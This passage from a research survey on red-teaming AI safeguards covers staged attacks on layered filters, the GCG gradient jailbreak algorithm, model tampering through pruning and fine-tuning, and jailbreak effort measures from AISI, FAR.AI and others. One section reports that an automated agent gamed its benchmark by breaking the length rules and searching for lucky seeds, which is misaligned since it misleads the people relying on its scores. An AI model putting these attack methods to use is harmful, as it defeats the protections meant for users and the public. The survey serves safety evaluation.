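In the earlier example, three independent layers each let through one attack in ten. If attackers can see only whether the whole attack worked, they will need about 1,000 tries. If they can tell which layer blocked them, they can get past the first in about ten tries, keep what worked and move on to the next, for a total of about 30 tries.

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on a system they built from open models, with one filter for requests and another for replies. The best ordinary attack they tried, which rewrites a request using persuasion techniques, failed on every item in a set of especially dangerous requests, even with 40 rewrites of each. Their staged attack found a weakness in each component separately, then exploited these weaknesses together in one message. It succeeded on 71 per cent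 of the requests, using only black-box access and information about which component had blocked each attempt.

They also developed an attack on a substitute system and transferred it to the target, where it succeeded on 33 per cent of the requests. To save time, they chose the most promising candidate attacks by testing them on the target's individual components, which an outsider might not be able to do. On the other hand, they had set the filters to reject 15 per cent of harmless requests, which is too strict for most products.

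The parts of the staged attack interfered with each other, because the text that defeated the filters also distracted the model, which then gave less useful answers. On a model with no filters, the staged attack did worse than the ordinary one. A tester who measured each part separately and multiplied the results would therefore have overestimated how well the whole attack worked. McKenzie and colleagues recommend that developers make all refusals look alike, so that attackers can't tell which layer stopped them.

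### Scoring an intrusion step by step

An attack on an AI system can be the start of a conventional network intrusion. In one of DTap's scenarios, an agent reads a malicious link in a Slack channel and a forged message in which a colleague appears to vouch for it, then downloads malware to the user's computer. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) simulates what might come next, with language models as the attackers. Starting from one compromised computer on a Windows test network, the model must get an administrator's credentials, move to another machine, read a protected file and remove its traces. Each study covers half of a campaign that a real intruder could carry out from start to finish.

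Mamun and colleagues divide the intrusion into nine tasks and specify the evidence required to count each as complete. For the file-reading task, for instance, the log must contain a record of the file being read. One model plans the intrusion, a program runs the commands, and a second copy of the model judges whether the evidence is there. The researchers checked these judgments by hand for the runs in which a human expert had written the plan.

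This scoring gives partial credit, so it can distinguish attackers that all fail to reach the goal and show where each got stuck. Given the expert's plan, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 completed all nine tasks, while Gemini 3 Pro completed three and DeepSeek-V3.2 one. In a harder scenario with ten tasks, no model completed more than six. These scores are the best of several runs by models from late 2025, so they don't measure what a typical attempt or a current model would achieve.

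Partial credit can mislead when the attacker writes its own list of tasks. Working alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of its 20 tasks in over three hours but never gained access to the target file. In another run, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 19 of its 20 tasks. It failed to get the administrator's credentials but found another route to the file and read it. A model can also raise its score by splitting easy work into more tasks. Testers should therefore report the number of completed tasks separately from whether the attacker reached its goal.

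### Multiplying the steps

Suppose an attacker needs five steps to steal a file through the office assistant, and each step works 80 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent and the attacker gets one try at each, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

If the attacker gets three tries at each step, a step fails only when all three fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992. All five steps succeed about 96 per cent of the time. Mamun and colleagues found that retries are realistic. In one run, the model needed four attempts to complete the first of the nine tasks.

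Each retry also gives defenders another chance to notice the attack. Suppose each try has a 10 per cent chance of detection, and detection ends the attack even if that try would have worked. The attacker then succeeds unnoticed with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and fails unnoticed and can retry with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The chance of completing a step within three tries is 0.72 × (1 + 0.18 + 0.18²), or about 0.873, and the chance of completing all five steps is about 51 per cent. If defenders can notice only failed tries, the chance of completing all five rises to about 86 per cent. So a test needs to record which actions would raise an alarm and how often they would do so.

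All these calculations assume that the steps are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose half of all companies are careless, so that each step works 95 per cent of the time, and half are careful, so that each step works 65 per cent of the time. The average is still 80 per cent. But with one try per step, the attack succeeds at about 77 per cent of careless companies and 12 per cent of careful ones, for an average of about 44 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if the steps were independent. With three tries per step, the average is about 90 per cent instead of 96. Shared weaknesses make long attacks more likely to succeed than multiplying the average rates would suggest, but retries help less because some are made at companies where every step is hard.

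Repeated tries can also fail for the same reason. In tests by Mamun and colleagues, one model tried 15 times to get an administrator's credentials, using three slightly different methods, and never succeeded. Treating those tries as independent would have made success look almost certain. A simple chain also leaves out alternative routes like the one Claude Opus 4.5 found. The safest way to estimate the success rate of a whole attack is to run all of it many times. The results for individual steps can then help explain where it fails.

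### What longer tests find and what they cost

Single-message tests miss attacks in which each message looks harmless on its own. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared single messages with conversations aimed at the same harmful goals and found that prompts which seem benign alone can become effective attacks in a conversation. In X-AgentRed, the judges could identify harm in the opening turn in 1.1 per cent of scenarios, and over the full run in 19.2 per cent.

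It is harder to tell how much of the difference comes from the conversation itself. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attacker succeeded 86 per cent of the time within five turns, compared with 35 per cent in one. But five separate messages, each with an independent 35 per cent chance, would succeed at least once about 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.65⁵). Real tries at the same request are not independent, so five separate messages would probably do worse. Still, a fair comparison would give both methods the same number of tries.

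*M2S* (2025) cites an even larger gap. Human testers using conversations beat strong defences on more than 70 per cent of HarmBench requests, while automated single messages had success rates below 10 per cent. These attacks differed in the kind of attacker as well as the number of turns, and the human attacks took a great deal of expert time. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found that protection against conversational attacks doesn't guarantee protection against single messages, or the reverse, even when the content is identical, so a conversational test can't replace a single-message one.

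Longer tests take more work. DTap required about 16,000 hours from 17 specialists over 20 months, plus $120,000 in fees for commercial models. Longer tests also give judges more chances to be wrong. If a judge is right 95 per cent of the time on each of nine steps, and its errors are independent, it scores the whole chain correctly only 63 per cent of the time.

The results are also hard to reproduce, because one different reply early on can change everything that follows. DTap avoids part of this problem by replaying fixed attacks in services that it can reset, but then the attacker no longer adapts. Reported success rates can differ widely even for the same attack on the same model. Zhang and colleagues report that Crescendo succeeded on 74.2 per cent of HarmBench requests against GPT-4o, or 64.8 per cent when three judges had to agree. Feng and colleagues, also using 159 HarmBench requests,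 report 43.4 per cent. The teams used different judges and settings, and the published figures alone aren't enough to tell which difference caused the gap.

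## What does white-box access let a tester find?

The attack loops described so far learn only from a model's replies. A tester who has the weights can also use gradients to search for prompts, or alter the model itself. A prompt found with gradients that works on the product is direct evidence of a weakness, because any user could type it. It is less clear what tests on an altered model show about the product, since most users of a commercial chatbot cannot alter the model.

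### Searching with gradients

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) introduced the best-known white-box attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG adds a short string of tokens, called a suffix, to a request the model would normally refuse, then adjusts the suffix until the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing. For the forged payroll note in the earlier example, the target opening might be "Sure, here is a note from the head of payroll". A model that has started this way will usually go on to write the note.

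GCG searches for the suffix s that minimises a quantity called the loss:

L(s) = −log p(y* | x, s)

Here x is the request, y* is the chosen opening, and p is the probability the model assigns to that opening given the request and the suffix. The loss falls towards zero as p approaches one. For example, raising p from one in a million to one in two lowers the loss from about 13.8 to 0.7.

Zou and colleagues targeted the opening of an answer because targeting a complete answer would tie the search to one wording and one request. Targeting a single word such as "Sure" would not be enough, since the model could also say it in response to a suffix that changed the subject and asked for a joke.

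The search is difficult because text comes in whole tokens. Someone attacking an image classifier can make a pixel very slightly darker, but a token can only be swapped for a different one. GCG uses gradients to decide which swaps are worth trying. With the usual settings, each step works like this:

1. The program calculates the gradient of the loss at each of the suffix's 20 positions. This gives an estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how much the loss would fall if that token took that position.
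2. It keeps the 256 most promising tokens for each position, which makes 5,120 possible swaps.
3. It picks 512 of these at random, runs the model on each, and makes the swap with the lowest loss.

The program repeats this 500 times, for a total of 256,000 evaluations. Without the gradient, checking every possible swap in a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would take 640,000 evaluations for a single step. GCG is still slow. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), the paper that introduced PAIR, reports that GCG takes 1.8 hours on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 34 seconds for PAIR.

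GCG can also look for a universal suffix, one meant to work on many requests, by adding up the losses for those requests. Zou and colleagues used 25 harmful requests to train one suffix for Vicuna and another for Llama 2, both small open models, and tried each on 100 new requests. The suffixes worked on 98 per cent of them with Vicuna and 84 per cent with Llama 2. They then trained suffixes on several open models at once and tried them on commercial chatbots whose weights they didn't have. At least one suffix worked on 86.6 per cent of requests with GPT-3.5, 46.9 per cent with GPT-4 and 2.1 per cent with Claude 2. They suggest that the attack transferred well to the GPT models because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's output. Longer searches could make transfer worse, apparently because the suffix became too closely fitted to the models it was trained on.

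### How reliable is gradient search?

GCG had lower success rates in the PAIR paper's later tests. With the same budget, it worked on 56 per cent of requests with a larger version of Vicuna and 2 per cent with Llama 2. Suffixes trained on Vicuna worked on GPT-4 only 4 per cent of the time. The two papers used different requests and judges, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

The choice of judge matters especially for GCG, because the attack optimises the opening of the reply and a crude judge may check little else. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that judging replies by their opening consistently overstated success compared with having a language model assess their meaning. It also reported successful GCG attacks on a model with 20 billion weights, about three times as many as the small models in the original experiments.

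Part of the trouble is how GCG chooses its candidates. It uses the gradient, which describes the effect of a very small change, but swapping one token for another is a large change. *TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies a further flaw. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, like a position in space, and the gradient gives the best direction to move. GCG's ranking doesn't separate the direction of a swap from its size, so it may place a long move in a somewhat wrong direction above a shorter one in the right direction.

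In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested whether the gradient helps. They planted instructions in the emails, bank records and other content of AgentDojo, a simulated environment that checks whether an agent carried out the attacker's action. In one experiment on the small open model Qwen3-4B, they replaced GCG's gradient-based shortlist with random tokens and kept the rest of the search the same. The random version succeeded about 33 per cent of the time and the gradient version about 25 per cent. The random version still needs more than the model's replies, because it compares token swaps by how probable they make the target reply.

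They also compared GCG with TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), a black-box method. In TAP, one model writes several versions of an attack, another scores the results, and the program keeps the best versions to build on. Against Qwen3-4B, TAP injections designed to work across many tasks succeeded in 45.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 24.1 per cent for GCG's. But GPT-5 wrote those TAP injections. When the weaker GPT-5-mini wrote them, TAP's rate fell to 10.7 per cent, less than half of GCG's. GCG was also limited to 30 tokens, while TAP wrote several sentences of persuasive text. *Making Them Ask and Answer* (2024) gives a similar warning about an earlier comparison, in which GCG could add only 20 tokens.

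GCG suffixes that had worked on Qwen3-4B transferred poorly to other companies' models. In tests by Hofer and colleagues, the suffixes succeeded in 25 to 36 per cent of attempts on a larger Qwen model, but in fewer than 2 per cent on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nasr and colleagues also consider gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. A failed gradient search therefore doesn't show that a model is safe.

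### AI agents that write the algorithm

Some of this weakness may come from poor algorithms, which AI agents can now improve. For *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the code and results of 33 existing attacks and asked it to devise a better one. The agent wrote a new program to search for jailbreaks, ran it with a fixed amount of compute, checked the score and tried again, 100 times in each run.

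The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agent practised on one harmful request, and the researchers tested its algorithms on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The best algorithms from the agent's two runs got 75 and 80 per cent of these past the model, compared with 47.5 per cent for the best existing algorithm. Several existing algorithms had scored better than the agent's on the practice request but did worse on the new ones.

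In a second experiment, the agent practised on a task with no harmful content, making three small models produce random strings of ten tokens. The researchers then used the resulting algorithm to attack Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. It succeeded in all 50 test cases, while the best existing algorithm succeeded in 82 per cent after automatic tuning. The new algorithm still needed the target's gradients to calculate each suffix, so the result doesn't help an attacker who has only black-box access. The attack also only had to make the model output one particular word, which is much easier than making an agent carry out a chain of actions.

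Most of the agent's progress came from combining and tuning published ideas. When it started with only the original GCG and internet access, its best loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full collection. Late in one run, after it had run out of real improvements, the agent gamed the test by making the suffix longer than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random starting points. Its practice score improved greatly, but the improvement didn't carry over to new requests. Anyone who automates red teaming this way therefore needs test cases that the agent can't see.

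*Claudini* argues that a defence should have to survive this kind of automated attack before anyone calls it robust. Its experiments show that better gradient attacks exist, but they compare these attacks only with other token-search methods. It is therefore unclear whether gradient attacks would find more weaknesses than attackers like TAP, which write ordinary text.

### Changing the model instead of the prompt

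In model tampering, a tester changes a model's activations or weights. Tampering methods differ in how much information they require about the harm being tested for.

A tester can perturb activations by adding calculated amounts to them as the model runs, without changing the weights. The tester can do this in the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens, or in a later layer. These numbers can change by any amount, so the tester can follow the gradient smoothly instead of jumping between tokens. Testers usually limit the size of the perturbation, but even a small one may produce activations that no actual text would.

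Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, normally to reduce the compute needed to run it. A common method called Wanda scores each weight by its size and the strength of the activations passing through it, then removes the lowest-scoring weights. The tester doesn't need any examples of harmful behaviour.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses less compute by training only a small set of added weights. A tester may fine-tune on harmful examples to undo the safety training, or on ordinary text to see whether the safeguards still work after the kind of fine-tuning that many customers do for innocent reasons.

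### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared these methods with attacks that change only the input. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and applied eight "unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a model lose particular knowledge, in this case biology that could help someone develop a weapon. They saved eight versions from each method, at different stages of training, and added one model that other researchers had published, making 65.

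They measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 0.25. They then tried to recover the knowledge with eleven attacks, five that changed the input and six that tampered with the model. Each attack had to work across the whole test, so it couldn't succeed just by forcing one particular answer.

| Attack | What it changes | Access it needs | Model runs | Gradient calculations |
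|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt | Input | Replies | 0 | 0 |
| PAIR (adapted) | Input | Replies | 1,920 | 0 |
| BEAST | Input | Token probabilities | 630 | 0 |
| AutoPrompt | Input | Gradients | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 |
| GCG | Input | Gradients | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
| Perturbing embeddings or a later layer (two attacks) | Activations | Activations and gradients | 600 each | 600 each |
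| Pruning | Weights | Weights | 224 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning by LoRA on ordinary text, and by LoRA or in full on biology papers (three attacks) | Weights | Weights | 1–16 each | 1–16 each |

The study compares changing the input with changing the model. This isn't simply a comparison of black-box and white-box testing, because two of the five input attacks use gradients, and BEAST, which builds a suffix by searching through likely continuations, uses token probabilities.

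Input and tampering attacks gave very different results on representation rerouting, the unlearning method that did best overall. The method lowered the model's WMDP-Bio score from 0.70 to 0.26, close to guessing, while preserving nearly all its general ability. The best input attack raised the score only to 0.28, so a tester who relied on prompts would have concluded that the method worked. The best tampering attack raised it to 0.66, so nearly all the knowledge was still recoverable.

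Most of the other methods gave similar results. Across the best version from each method, no input attack scored above 0.39, while tampering brought seven of the eight to between 0.57 and 0.71. The exception, TAR, reached only 0.36, but TAR had damaged the model so badly that its output was often not fluent.

Most of the hazardous knowledge must have been in the models before fine-tuning. Che and colleagues used papers on hazardous biology for some of their fine-tuning and harmless biology papers for some of the rest. A single training step on 64 harmless examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. Such a small amount of harmless text could hardly have taught the models so much.

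The input attacks may have looked weaker than they were because GCG ran for only 10 to 50 steps, compared with the usual 500. But even these short runs took far more computation than the fine-tuning attacks.

Che and colleagues also looked for patterns in which models resisted which attacks. They used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors that account for most of the variation in a table of results. Three factors explained 89 per cent of the variation in success across the eleven attacks, far more than they would if every attack exploited a separate weakness. The five input attacks were particularly alike, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97, so running all five provides much less evidence than five unrelated attacks would. Tampering attacks were less closely related to each other and to the input attacks.

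### Predicting attacks that nobody has tried

Developers want to know how a model will respond to prompts that attackers haven't invented yet. To study this, Che and colleagues tested whether tampering results could predict the success of input attacks. They treated the input attacks as unknown because none of the unlearning methods had trained against them.

The website OwnYourAI, in its summary of the study, gives the correlations with the best input attack as 0.87 for pruning, 0.84 for fine-tuning on ordinary text, 0.66 for perturbing a later layer and 0.58 for perturbing the embeddings. The correlation was −0.16 for the more effective of the two fine-tuning attacks that used biology papers, but that attack did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models, so its result could serve as a cautious estimate of the worst that a prompt might do. In a talk, *Powering up AI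 Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper drew the same distinction between predicting how well input attacks do and estimating their worst case, and suggested pruning as a stand-in for input attacks that a tester doesn't know about.

The cautious estimate can be much higher than what prompts achieve. For the model in the example above, tampering gave 0.66 and the best prompt gave 0.28. A developer who had only the tampering result could not tell whether prompts would recover almost nothing or almost everything.

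The UK's AI Security Institute provided a harder check, a private input attack that only the team members affiliated with the institute knew about. The correlations were weaker for this attack, but its success still clearly correlated with that of pruning and of fine-tuning on ordinary text. Fine-tuning on biology papers matched or beat the private attack on 60 of the 65 models. When the researchers switched to the institute's own test of biological capabilities, however, they learned little from the tampering results that they couldn't learn from the models' WMDP-Bio scores. Che and colleagues conclude that tampering may help predict the success of new attacks, but not necessarily performance on new tasks.

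Adding tampering results to input-attack results also improved predictions of worst-case success, but not of average success. When predictions used four attacks, including tampering raised the correlation between predicted and actual worst-case success from 0.77 to 0.83.

These findings rest on less evidence than 65 independent models would provide, because all of the models came from the same original and most were successive versions from the same eight training runs. Che and colleagues do not treat their significance figures as formal tests.

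Their smaller study of jailbreaks also gave mixed results. They tested eight versions of Llama 3 that other developers had trained to refuse harmful requests, and one trained to comply with everything. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five input attacks on the first eight but not on the last. But it generally did no better than Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from Haize Labs. So fine-tuning doesn't always give an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve through conversation.

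### Testing beyond the expected load

The main objection to tampering tests is that they may reveal behaviour that no outsider could trigger. If a company keeps its weights secret and doesn't offer fine-tuning, its customers can't prune the model or change its activations. They can only send inputs, and perhaps no input would recover the hidden knowledge. Holding back such a model because of a tampering result could lose a useful product for no gain in safety.

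Che and colleagues reply with an argument from safety engineering. Engineers design buildings to bear several times the expected load because they can't foresee every stress. Testers can't foresee every prompt either, since there are more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. A search that finds nothing therefore proves only that this search failed. If tampering easily brings back a dangerous ability, the developer knows that safety depends on nobody finding the right prompt. If this reasoning is correct, outside testers of closed models need more access than a chat interface gives them.

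The analogy with testing a beam at three times its expected load is imperfect, because fine-tuning isn't simply more of the same stress as prompting, and nobody knows how many clever prompts equal one training step. The correlations that Che and colleagues found are a first attempt to relate the two, but so far they cover only one small model and one field of knowledge. A bad tampering result is therefore a good reason to investigate further and to avoid claiming that the knowledge is gone, but it doesn't by itself establish that customers are in danger. A good result is more informative, because a model that stays safe after serious attempts at fine-tuning probably has little hidden ability for an attacker to recover.

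The objection also doesn't apply to every closed model. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, and Che and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 through such a service on as few as ten examples was enough to jailbreak it. A closed model's weights can also leak.

### When the weights are public

Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, so tampering is an ordinary threat to such models. Yet Che and colleagues note that Meta doesn't mention tampering attacks in its published accounts of red teaming Llama 2 and Llama 3.

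In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set out to make such tests routine. They attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, including harmful fine-tuning, fine-tuning on harmless data and perturbing embeddings. For each combination of model and attack, a program tried 40 settings, because a poorly chosen setting can make a model look resistant. The researchers measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores replies from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is.

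They also required the altered model to keep at least 90 per cent of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Otherwise an attack could produce a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to be useful. When they dropped this requirement, the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B got 18 per cent of the MMLU-Pro questions right, down from 59 per cent.

Even with the requirement, all 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. On 14 of them, the highest score came from a form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes the model on harmful requests combined with jailbreak prompts. Fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more harmful, so a customer could weaken the safeguards without meaning to.

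Most of these models, and all of those in the study by Che and colleagues, had at most 8 billion weights. In a preliminary check on larger models, Hossain and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune models on just 64 harmful examples. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached a harmfulness score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. This is good evidence that tampering still works on larger models, but the experiment didn't test whether tampering predicts the success of new prompts on them. It also covered only refusals, not attempts to remove knowledge.

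Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences designed to resist tampering to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. Some looked better under weaker attacks. After tuning, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attacker could take at most 64 training steps and only 2 per cent of the training data was harmful. Under the full LoRA attack, the score was at least 0.82 with or without the tuning.

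## What can black-box testers find, and how much effort does it take?

Like most attackers of a commercial chatbot, a black-box tester has an account and a text box. The test therefore covers the whole product, including safeguards outside the model.

OpenAI describes several layers of protection for GPT-6 Astra. The model refuses some requests, separate classifiers look for abuse, and OpenAI looks for misuse after the fact and acts against the people responsible. OpenAI can also make the model more cautious for users flagged as potentially high risk, so two people who send the same prompt may get different answers. Anthropic's classifiers detect cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5 and send them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A tester who had only Fable 5's weights would not see this rerouting. Anthropic has also published a list of the harms these classifiers are and aren't meant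 to prevent, which helps outsiders distinguish a successful attack from a request the company chose to allow.

If the provider has exempted the tester's account from bans and message limits, however, the test covers the filters but not the bans.

A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, and others can repeat it to check. Failing to find a flaw proves much less, because the testers may have stopped too early or missed an idea that someone else will have later. Testers therefore often report how much effort an attack took, in hours, dollars or number of tries. These measures are hard to compare, and *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective.

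### Hours of expert time

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a red team that poses as attackers and records how long it takes to break each system. By December 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the team had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The forbidden information these jailbreaks extracted was almost as accurate as answers from a similarly capable model without safeguards.

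The time needed to break some systems had risen sharply. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using an attack that was already public, but the second took more than seven hours because the team had to develop a new attack. AISI describes this as a fortyfold increase in expert effort.

The seven hours include the time spent inventing the new attack, but that comparison leaves out the time somebody else had spent inventing the public one. If the new attack became public, the next person might also need only minutes, until the developer blocked it. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop something similar, but a novice could skip that work by copying an existing attack.

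The effort needed also varies by model and subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, described a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. This difference helps explain why a company can report strong safeguards and then see users post toxic output from the same model. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. Davies called time "a pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones.

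More capable models were not much harder to break. AISI compared models' robustness to attacks from a public competition with their scores on GPQA, a difficult science test. The scores explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI thinks the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much its developer invests in them.

Developers use AISI's findings to fix their systems, so a published attack time may describe a version that no longer exists. During biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new ways to create universal jailbreaks.

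In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team at AISI had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. Another system, which the article doesn't name for safety reasons, gave instructions for making a lethal mixture after the team's software sent it thousands of automated prompts.

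The six-hour result was for hacking and the seven-hour result was for biology, so they don't show a trend. But six hours is much longer than the 10 minutes Davies gave in December for harms outside biology. Although the models were different, the gap suggests that at least one company has extended its stronger defences to hacking.

As attacks become automated, expert hours measure less of the total effort. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, in Nvidia A100 equivalents, to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A single A100 would need about 80 years to do the same work.

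### A price in dollars

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures effort in money. Its leaderboard, launched in July 2026, estimates what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) starts with 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, such as a fictional setting, a persona or a way of encoding text. Most were adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. They can be combined into more than 100 million attacks.

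The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 put together by an experienced red teamer. Their test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. They tried attacks that worked on at least half of these on 24 different requests, and those that again worked on at least half on all 72. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the requests in at least one domain.

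| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Expertise made a large difference with the two weaker models. The share of attacks that were universal rose from 6.3 to 77 per cent for Grok and from 1.8 to 46 per cent for Gemini. But the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more effectively. Random and expert-guided attacks did well in nearly the same domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

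In the full results of FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, most of the jailbreaks found at random worked in only one domain, and even the expert-guided attacks included no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5. These results don't support FAR.AI's claim in its launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that extracted harmful information in every domain.

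The prices also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so someone starting from nothing would have to spend more. They still show which models are harder to break.

FAR.AI describes the result for the two strongest models as "not a certificate of safety". Even if 0.3 per cent of all possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all about one time in twenty. Among 100 million combinations, 0.3 per cent would be 300,000 working attacks.

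The test also used only static attacks. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies because running them on so many requests would have cost too much, but they acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. So Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood recombined versions of familiar tricks, which is easier than withstanding AISI's experts.

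The scoring was also strict, so the true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher than the table shows. Timm and colleagues compared their automated judges with human labels on 600 replies. The judges wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6 per cent of real successes. If those errors were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 80 per cent of requests would score only about 62 per cent and would not count as universal.

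The result for GPT-5.6 Sol also shows the difference between a model and a product. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59 per cent of requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 91.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, in cyber or any other area. The two tests used different prompts, but OpenAI's classifiers probably blocked some attacks that the model alone would not have refused.

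### One answer at a time

Someone planning a long project needs a universal jailbreak because they will have many questions, but getting a single forbidden answer takes only one prompt that works once. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested how often automated attackers can get single forbidden answers. The first version of the study, from June 2026, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, and Franco later added Fable 5.1.

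The study used 7,826 harmful requests on subjects ranging from insults to malware. One attack, TAP, ran a branching search for up to three rounds. Another rewrote each request once to make it more persuasive, without feedback from the target. A set of static attacks used fixed disguises, such as encoding the request or presenting it as an encyclopedia article. An answer counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified it as harmful. The rates below are shares of attempts.

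| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| TAP and persuasion combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

The fixed disguises succeeded in only 97 of almost 94,000 attempts on the first two models. A red team that used only such attacks would have wrongly concluded that the models were almost impossible to break.

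Franco got hundreds of harmful answers from Fable 5, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. These results are compatible because FAR.AI required one fixed attack to work on most requests in a dangerous domain, whereas Franco's attacker could write a new prompt for every request. Many of Franco's requests were also on subjects that developers guard less heavily. In cybersecurity, which both studies covered, only 0.28 per cent of Franco's TAP and persuasion attempts on Fable 5 succeeded.

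Part of Fable 5's advantage came from not replying. It returned an empty response to 44 per cent of the TAP and persuasion attempts, compared with 9 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 24 per cent for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that got a reply, TAP succeeded 9.7 per cent of the time on Fable 5, 10.1 per cent on Opus 4.8 and 12.1 per cent on Fable 5.1. This comparison is imperfect because each model replied to a different set of prompts. An empty response is as useless to an attacker as a refusal, but this protection could shrink if Anthropic made the model more willing to answer. A black-box tester can't tell whether an empty response came from the model or from a filter.

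Fable 5.1, the newer model, was less resistant to persuasion than Fable 5, even among attempts that got a reply. One persuasive rewrite succeeded in 9.5 per cent of those attempts on Fable 5.1 and 0.7 per cent on Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the gap, and considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size.

Timm and colleagues also found that a newer version of a model can be safer in one domain and no safer in others. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains they produced a similar or larger number on Grok 4.5. Testers therefore can't assume that results from the previous version still apply.

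Franco tested the models through a hosted gateway and did not reproduce the filters and monitoring of a finished product. Those safeguards would probably lower the success rates. The judges also disagreed widely. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20 per cent of the candidate successes as harmful, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5 per cent as harmful. Fable 5 was the most robust model regardless of how many judges had to agree, but Opus 4.8 was less robust than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough.

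### What repeated tries add

Even with a success rate of 1 per cent, an attacker may succeed by trying again. How much retrying helps depends on whether every request has a small chance of working or a few requests work easily and the rest never do.

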